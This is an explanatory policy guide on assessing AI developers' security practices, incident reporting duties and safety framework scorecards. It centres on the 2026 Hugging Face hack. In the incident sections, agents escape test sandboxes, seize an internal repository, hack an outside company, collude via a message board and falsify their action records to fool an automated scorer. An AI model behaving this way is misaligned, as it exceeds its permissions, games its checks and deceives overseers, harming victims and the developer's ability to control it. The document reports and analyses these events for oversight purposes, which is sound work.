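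Anthropic says that more dangerous models, those that reach CB-2 or its threshold for automated AI research, would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4). For models that reach the automated research threshold, it adds that not even a company's chief executive should be able to bypass the rules on internal use. Anthropic recommends both measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It does plan ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

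Google DeepMind takes a similar position. It recommends level 2 for its thresholds on biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for AI that greatly accelerates research, and level 4 for AI that automates research, though it says the whole field must adopt level 4 together. It may also proceed with a model secured below the recommended level if that security matches what others apply to similar models, so it could justify weak security if security is weak across the industry.

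Level 2 appears to fall below the Code's minimum, because RAND's level 2 isn't meant to stop insiders. Google has signed the Code and may well protect its models better than its own framework recommends. An expert who read only the framework would underestimate what the law requires of Google.

xAI's claim is the easiest to prove false. The company says it has already implemented security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. If a criminal gang walked off with its weights, or a test showed that one easily could, California could ask whether xAI had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

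### What certificates establish

OpenAI also cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, which are widely used checks on ordinary business security. They show that someone outside the company has examined at least part of its system.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The auditor might pick a sample of employees who left during that period and check whether each lost access promptly.

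ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company has a system for identifying its risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

In both cases, the company largely decides which systems the check covers. A certificate for the service that handles customers' conversations could be genuine without covering the cluster where the company trains its next model. SOC 2 reports can also leave out the controls of suppliers, such as the company that runs the data centre.

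Neither check establishes that the company could resist a state attacker. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every request to copy weights, and an auditor examines 25 requests and finds two approvals for each. This is good evidence that staff follow the procedure, but it doesn't show whether an administrator can copy the weights without making a request.

OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" three further ISO standards, which is a weaker claim than certification. Those standards cover cloud services and personal data, so they are less relevant to the theft of model weights.

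An expert who receives a certificate or report should ask:

- Does it cover the systems that store unreleased weights, the training clusters and the test environments?
- Which data centres and suppliers does it leave out?
- What period does it cover, and what has the company changed since?
- Which controls failed, and did the auditor test the repairs?
- Did anyone try to steal the weights, or did the auditor only examine records?

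No frontier AI law specifically requires either certificate. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses recognised standards, and OpenAI named these checks in its compliance framework. If OpenAI stopped the audits or let its certification lapse without changing the framework, it might be breaking the law.

### Testing the controls

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into an agreed set of systems. A red team has a broader task, such as obtaining a copy of the weights by any permitted route, including by deceiving staff. A successful attempt proves that a route exists, but a failed one shows only that the team didn't find one in the time it had, under the rules it had agreed to. A month-long test by five people can't show that a developer would withstand the thousand attackers in RAND's level 5.

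The report on such a test should therefore state the team's goal, time, budget and starting access, and whether the company's security staff knew about the test. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it expected independent tests by red-teamers who had done well in competitions, and an audit of a sample of its controls. Its 2026 policy omits those details, so an expert should ask whether the tests continue.

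Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, are the only one of these checks that an outsider can usually begin without a special agreement, but they test only part of a developer's security. The Code recommends them for public-facing systems, while model weights should be stored on systems that are much harder to reach. Some of Anthropic's bounties reward people for getting past its classifiers, which is little evidence of whether they could steal the model.

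Interviews can reveal shortcuts that don't appear in a policy. An expert might ask several engineers separately how they would move a copy of a model to another machine in an emergency, and how many people could do it alone. If their answers differ from the written procedure, the expert knows which records to examine.

Access logs record what people did, and an expert can compare a sample of entries with the approvals for them. But a thief who bypassed the logging system would leave no entry to sample, so it helps to start from another source as well. For example, the expert could choose storage devices in the data centre and check that each appears in the company's register.

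Experts also need numbers to judge some promises. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. If a company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them out takes two million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At 100 megabytes per second, it takes less than six hours. Neither limit would do much to stop a model from attacking another company, because the commands it would need to send are tiny compared with the weights.

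A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker can copy weights and leave the original file unchanged, so the owner may never know. Even a company that discovers a theft doesn't have to report it as weight theft under SB 53 unless the theft results in death or injury.

### Secrecy and confidential review

Developers have a good reason to keep some security details private, because a network diagram or a list of monitoring tools would help an attacker as much as an auditor. RAND accepts that companies hold information they can't responsibly share, but warns that one security team's peculiar view of the threat could affect people far outside the company.

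Confidential review can largely solve this problem. The reviewer sees the details and publishes a conclusion, and the public learns who did the review, what they examined and whether they agreed with the company. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of a risk report must not disclose confidential information but may publish their disagreements. They also judge whether the company's redactions are reasonable and whether the redactions hide anything relevant to those disagreements.

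The AI Office receives similar detail from the Code's signatories. Each must describe all of a model's security measures to the Office, with no redactions except those required by national security law. It must also send any available reports from external security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. But the Code calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that considers its own expertise adequate may have no report to send.

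Some companies withhold more than security requires. A company can name the kind of attacker it plans for, the systems an audit covered or the date of its last red-team test without helping an attacker much. Amazon publishes the encryption standard it uses for model data and says that its engineers need hardware security tokens to access that data. If Amazon can publish those details, OpenAI could at least say which attackers it aims to stop.

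### Changes after the 2026 test-environment failures

SB 53 may have required some of the tighter controls OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face hack, because of what OpenAI had written in its compliance framework less than two months earlier.

OpenAI had promised sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default. If its test environment didn't match that description, OpenAI had to repair it to comply with its own framework. OpenAI also wrote that after investigating an incident it "takes steps to implement longer-term solutions to address root causes". These passages support a legal duty to fix the fault, but they don't determine how strong the new controls had to be. OpenAI could also argue that "by default" allowed exceptions, or that the framework didn't cover every internal model in the test.

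The stated purpose of the Code's sandbox requirement is to stop models from copying themselves out, but a model can attack another company without moving its weights. The Code also requires companies to keep the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control acceptable. This general duty fits the hack better, but it lets the company choose the measures.

An expert should count repairs that restored what OpenAI had already promised as compliance, and assess any controls that went further separately. The expert should then check whether those stricter controls appear in a revised compliance framework. If OpenAI has described them only in a blog post, it can later relax them without having to publish a justification under SB 53.

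## Judging incident response

Besides making repairs after an incident, a company decides whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail. The law leaves many of those decisions to the company, so they are a good place to look for conduct that goes beyond the legal minimum.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models, including models they use only internally. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

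- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

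A single injury is enough to meet the threshold for theft of model weights or loss of control, but the clause on catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone gets hurt, and only if every part of it is met. If a model escapes openly, does limited damage and injures nobody, the developer doesn't have to report the escape. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois will have the same gap from 2027, because all three states define the term identically.

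The EU's Code of Practice covers more incidents. According to METR, signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property, even if no one is injured.

### What a report contains and who sees it

California requires only four items in an incident report: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

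The Code requires much more of its signatories. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend.

The public sees little of this. Developers submit their Californian reports confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the submissions page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office.

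Neither SB 53 nor METR's summary of the other three regimes includes a duty to tell the victim or the public about an incident. Other laws or a contract may require it, such as when personal data leaks. Otherwise, a company that promptly warns a victim does more than the frontier AI laws require.

### The Hugging Face hack

The Hugging Face hack shows how much can depend on these voluntary decisions. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

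| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents (models working on their own with software tools) exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and decide they don't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software repository, and take it offline |
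| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems |
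| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish a separate investigation |

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected its own models to it. Hugging Face's blog post, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), described an attack run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

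Hugging Face's own investigation also helped OpenAI make that connection. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach, and that it had found the same account on that service. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to work out what its agents had done.

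### When the reports would have been due

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the table uses 20 July as the start date for every regime so that they can be compared.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July |
| California, any other critical safety incident | 15 days | 4 August |
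| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| Code, death | 10 days | 30 July |
| Code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 4 August |

The 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police. New York and Illinois will have the same rule. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the hack put anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

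OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, sooner than any deadline that might have applied to the hack. But this is true only if 20 July counts as the date of discovery. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", and OpenAI had seen related misconduct for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

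Those signs concerned earlier events, so they couldn't have triggered the reporting deadline for a hack that hadn't happened yet. They might have mattered under a broader law. If a state had required developers to report within 72 hours of discovering that a model had taken control of their internal systems, OpenAI would have had to report its 5 July discovery by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

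A state office probably couldn't have prevented the attack in three days. But preparing the report might have made someone senior look closely at what the agents were doing. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the agents had built a message board, or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

### Did any of the duties apply?

New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, which leaves California's law and the EU's rules.

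Three of SB 53's four clauses clearly don't apply, because no deaths or injuries were reported and nobody has suggested damage approaching $1 billion. Only the deception clause could have required a report, and only if the models crossed the law's computing threshold.

Arnold and Llerena examined that clause in July and doubted that the hack met all three conditions. On the first, they thought the models might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. The second was easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered the third, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the hack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

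The evidence of deception became stronger in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that at least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications it found were small trials, aimed at fooling an automated scorer rather than people. But the scorer and the records were OpenAI's, and SB 53 doesn't require a model's deception to be aimed at a person.

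Whether the incident met the condition on catastrophic risk is still open to argument. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 treats as routes to catastrophe. The clause concerns the risk an incident demonstrates, so a lack of serious harm doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI itself wrote that the capabilities "represent a critical shift in the security landscape". The opposing argument is that a break-in at one AI company, however skilful, falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

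California officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified records, although his office may have had information that the public lacked. His view carries weight but doesn't bind a court. An expert could reasonably describe OpenAI's disclosure as voluntary under SB 53, while noting that this is arguable.

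The deception clause also has a practical flaw. A developer may not know whether its model deceived it until it has studied the model's records, which can take weeks. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that reports are supposed to reveal. A developer that investigates less will find fewer incidents to report.

The case for a duty to report is stronger in Europe. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which may fall outside the AI Act because OpenAI never meant to sell it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. One of the GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and others read private data. If OpenAI offered that model in the EU, the hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, with a report due by 25 July. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced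 safeguards, which it doesn't sell.

The rules already applied in July, although the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them. Telling the public wouldn't have replaced a report to the AI Office, so an expert should ask OpenAI whether it sent one, and when.

OpenAI has since suggested a way to close the Californian gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits that description well. But the passage Engadget quotes would require monitoring, and a developer could monitor its models closely without telling a victim anything.

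Arnold and Llerena would instead require a short report on any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. Events like those of 5 July would probably qualify. In November Ziosi and colleagues also urged California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### How quickly victims heard

To judge how fast a company notified a victim, an expert needs four dates: when the incident began, when the company first saw signs of it, when it understood its own role, and when it told the victim. A company with poor monitoring could meet every legal deadline and still leave a victim uninformed for months.

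In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI messaged Hugging Face nine days after the attack started but less than a day after discovering it, so most of the delay was in detection.

OpenAI's record with the other victims is harder to assess. On 28 July it updated its original disclosure to say that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", but gave no dates for those notices. An expert could ask the service owners when they were notified and whether the account holders were told too.

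A case involving Australia's Medicare portal took much longer. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the company responsible learned of it in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it, depending on the date in August. It apologised on 6 October.

The American and European deadlines are a useful comparison, although they concern reports to other authorities. The company would have met a 15-day limit only if it learned of the access on 26 August or later. If it learned at any time in August, it would have missed New York's 72-hour limit and the Code's five-day limit. A company needs time to establish what happened, but it can first send a short warning and explain that it is still investigating.

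The apology came 26 days after the government heard about the incident. An expert should record the two dates separately, because an apology does not help a victim secure its systems.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time, and that none of these incidents triggered California's law, SB 53. Anthropic's public disclosure therefore appears to have gone beyond what the law required.

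About three months may have passed between the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins and the public disclosure. Anthropic may have taken months to notice, or it may have noticed early and said nothing. Those would be very different failures, and only the date of discovery can distinguish them. The date of public disclosure also doesn't show when each of the three organisations was told. If Anthropic told them all as soon as it found out, it treated them better than the gap suggests.

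### Publishing the cause

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it linked its agents to the hack. SB 53 would have required only the four basic items, even if the hack had counted as a critical safety incident. The Code requires a root-cause analysis, but that goes to the AI Office. OpenAI therefore published its analysis voluntarily, though the Code may have required at least some of the work behind it.

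The report answers several questions that Arnold and Llerena had listed in July, such as how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. It also includes embarrassing facts that a company wanting only to look open could have left out, including the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

First accounts of an incident are often wrong, so an expert should also check whether a company corrects them. On 21 July OpenAI said one of the models was "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and the August report described the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

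A full account of the cause should explain why the models behaved as they did, as well as how they got out. METR argues for tracing misconduct to particular training runs where possible, and for checking whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR and Redwood conducted a narrower investigation.

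### What METR and Redwood could examine

No frontier AI law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate the hack. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, partly in support of its lawyers. METR and Redwood were more independent. They took no payment for the work, although OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

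On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misconduct. OpenAI proposed the last question.

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

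For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added a much larger set, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any outside investigator who depends on a company for data could use a similar check.

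Their work changed the public account of the hack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's first account had missed this motive, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks.

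But the investigators could not examine everything:

- Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.
- It also excluded the earlier misconduct during training, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.
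- They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, and had to request it.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. The review's formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, so the investigators had little evidence about the weeks in which OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hack.

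Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read much of the evidence. Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words long. The investigators caught the model making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators protected themselves by stating at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerns how the company trained and used the main model, information an outsider would want in order to explain the model's behaviour.

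The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and why. It can't support a claim that OpenAI responded well, because the investigators agreed not to assess the response. Evaluators already working inside the company might have seen the earlier alerts as they happened.

### Checking the changes

Apart from its new security controls, OpenAI promised to change how its staff respond to alerts. Automated monitors now read models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also writing rules on who may stop a test and who decides when to notify victims.

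SB 53 doesn't set a 30-minute limit, so an expert should check whether OpenAI has added the limit to its compliance framework, as with the new security controls.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside evaluator could test this by running the monitor on the saved transcripts. The evaluator should also run it on ordinary work, because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the breach, and staff would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

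A better monitor solves only part of the problem. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July reached OpenAI's staff, who investigated and found real misconduct. They let the test continue after the first alert, and OpenAI resumed testing within two days of the second. An expert should therefore ask for the record of serious alerts since August, including how long staff took to judge each one and how often they stopped the work. Unannounced drills would show whether staff are willing to halt an important test when they aren't sure anything is wrong.

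## What public documents can show

Outsiders can read everything a developer publishes, but not its record of alerts. They can use public documents to establish what a company promised and when, whether it later weakened the promise, and whether it published the documents it promised. Several groups have also used public documents to score companies against each other, though those scores need careful reading.

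### Keeping a list of promises

The basic tool is a dated list with one row for each promise, recording its exact wording, the document and version it appears in, the date it took effect and any deadline. The expert should save a copy of every document, because companies often retire pages or bury them deep in their websites. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both practices, based on a review of hundreds of web pages.

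An expert can use this list to check whether a developer has published the documents it promised. In July 2025, for example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The case appears in Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

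Outsiders can learn of other broken promises only if the company admits them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. An expert should record both that Anthropic disclosed a small breach and that it then relaxed the rule.

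### Comparing two versions

When a company revises a policy, the expert compares the old and new versions line by line. Some companies publish a redline, a copy with the changes marked. By July 2026, Anthropic had published redlines for four of the seven revisions it lists. It had not published one for the complete rewrite of February 2026, so readers have to match the old and new passages themselves, subject by subject.

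A change of a few words in the May 2025 revision narrowed the group of insiders covered by Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an insider had to be both sophisticated and compromised by a state to fall outside the standard. Version 2.2 excluded insiders who met either condition.

| Type of insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
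|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated, no link to a state | Covered | Covered |
| Unsophisticated, compromised by a state | Covered | Excluded |
| Sophisticated, no link to a state | Covered | Excluded |
| Sophisticated, compromised by a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

Anthropic called this footnote edit a "minor revision", but it removed two groups of insiders from the standard. Experts should read footnotes and definitions as closely as the main text, and judge the size of a change for themselves.

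A change of verb can also weaken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and two of xAI's, and found many places where a firm promise had become optional or vague.

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
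| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | AI research accelerating "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |

Neither company published a clear reason for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or were backing away from their commitments. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its pause pledge, which shows that companies can explain such changes more fully.

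A fair comparison of a framework's versions also counts what was added. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, praised Google DeepMind's updated framework for also covering manipulation, misaligned models and internal use.

Promises that disappear are the easiest to miss, because nothing in the new document points to them. To find them, the expert has to look for each promise from the old version in the new one. For example, in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and warned that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version. Before calling a promise abandoned, the expert should check the company's other documents, since the promise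 may have moved there.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out press reports and leaks. Two authors scored every indicator separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

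The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed only in July 2024.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. Only Anthropic gave any sign of having a programme to detect insider threats. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, at 34%. The need for secrecy might excuse the low score on weights but not the low score on reporting, because a reward for finding flaws works only if outsiders know about it.

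The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. This average is inflated because the eight companies without models that generate sound or images automatically received full scores on this commitment. Four of the 30 indicators concern marking, so this added 13 percentage points to each of those companies' total scores.

The study measures disclosure, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. A company may have kept its promise without saying so, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge such prominent public promises by public evidence. They also point out that at least one company satisfied each indicator on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

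### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the promises in twelve companies' frameworks, ignoring system cards, research papers and everything else. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted sections: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%, with wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

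In a revised edition from 2026, the scores are:

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These figures are low partly because the researchers chose an ambitious standard that no AI company yet meets. It is more useful to compare them with the 54% that a framework would get if it combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying promises that competitors have already made.

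Some gaps are industry-wide. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which limits how far those reports can be relied on. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. The researchers accept that nobody yet knows how to prevent some of these risks, but point out that outsiders still can't tell how prepared a company is.

### How the weights affect a score

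Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. One of the criteria used to calculate that score concerns promises to halt work if safeguards fall short, and Anthropic got 50% for it.

This criterion counts for a fifth of a group about thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic got 33%, 24% and 10% on the other parts of the group, so its score for the group was:

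(0.30 × 33) + (0.30 × 24) + (0.20 × 10) + (0.20 × 50) = 29%

The group counts for 65% of the section on analysing risk. The other 35% concerns how much risk a company will accept, where Anthropic got 7%:

(0.65 × 29) + (0.35 × 7) = 21%

Anthropic got 26%, 41% and 49% in the other three sections, and the overall score is the average of all four:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%

The promise to halt therefore counts for 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or about 3%, of the total. If Anthropic had deleted it and changed nothing else, its overall score would have fallen by only 1.6 percentage points. For a reader who thinks this promise matters more than most of the others, the score for that criterion is more useful than the total.

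Different weights can also change which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, mainly because it scored 49% on governance and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance counted for 10% of the total and the other three sections for 30% each, OpenAI would lead with 32.9% to Anthropic's 31.3%.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

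Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling highly advanced AI. The evidence predates the Hugging Face hack, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI handled it.

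The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The index mixes promises, disclosure and conduct. It grades the wording of frameworks, whether companies publish the instructions they give their models, and how the models perform on safety benchmarks. The index is broader than either of the other studies, but a single grade is hard to interpret because a company could get a C for good promises and poor conduct, or the reverse. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores don't establish how safely a particular model performs in use.

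Developers' rankings can change depending on what a study measures. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' study because its framework describes possible threats in more detail and uses less optional wording. But the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that looks beyond frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Where scorecards mislead

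A company can raise some of these scores just by writing more. Amazon got the highest mark for its measures to protect model weights, 74% against 40% for OpenAI and Anthropic, after describing its security over nearly three pages. That is good evidence of openness, but it doesn't show that Amazon's weights are harder to steal. xAI got 75% for reporting its risks publicly, a month or more after it released Grok 4 without a model card.

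Companies with weaker models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers scored highest. They suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but also that a company with weaker models may face less pressure to keep its promises.

Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should put these practices in writing, even if doing so exposes them to liability, because outsiders need something to hold them to. They concede that they may overrate a company that breaks detailed promises and underrate one that follows good practices without publishing them. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for a threshold set far too high. Only someone with inside access can correct these errors.

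A company can score worse for disclosing its own shortfalls. Anyone counting broken promises in 2024 would have found four shortfalls at Anthropic, because Anthropic looked for and published them, and perhaps none at a company that never checked. The index's new indicator for major incidents carries a similar risk, although it also covers how well a company responded.

Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving credit for any adequate step towards a commitment, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A scorer who wants to encourage disclosure could instead record separately how each breach came to light, and treat breaches the company reported itself more leniently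 than those a journalist uncovered.

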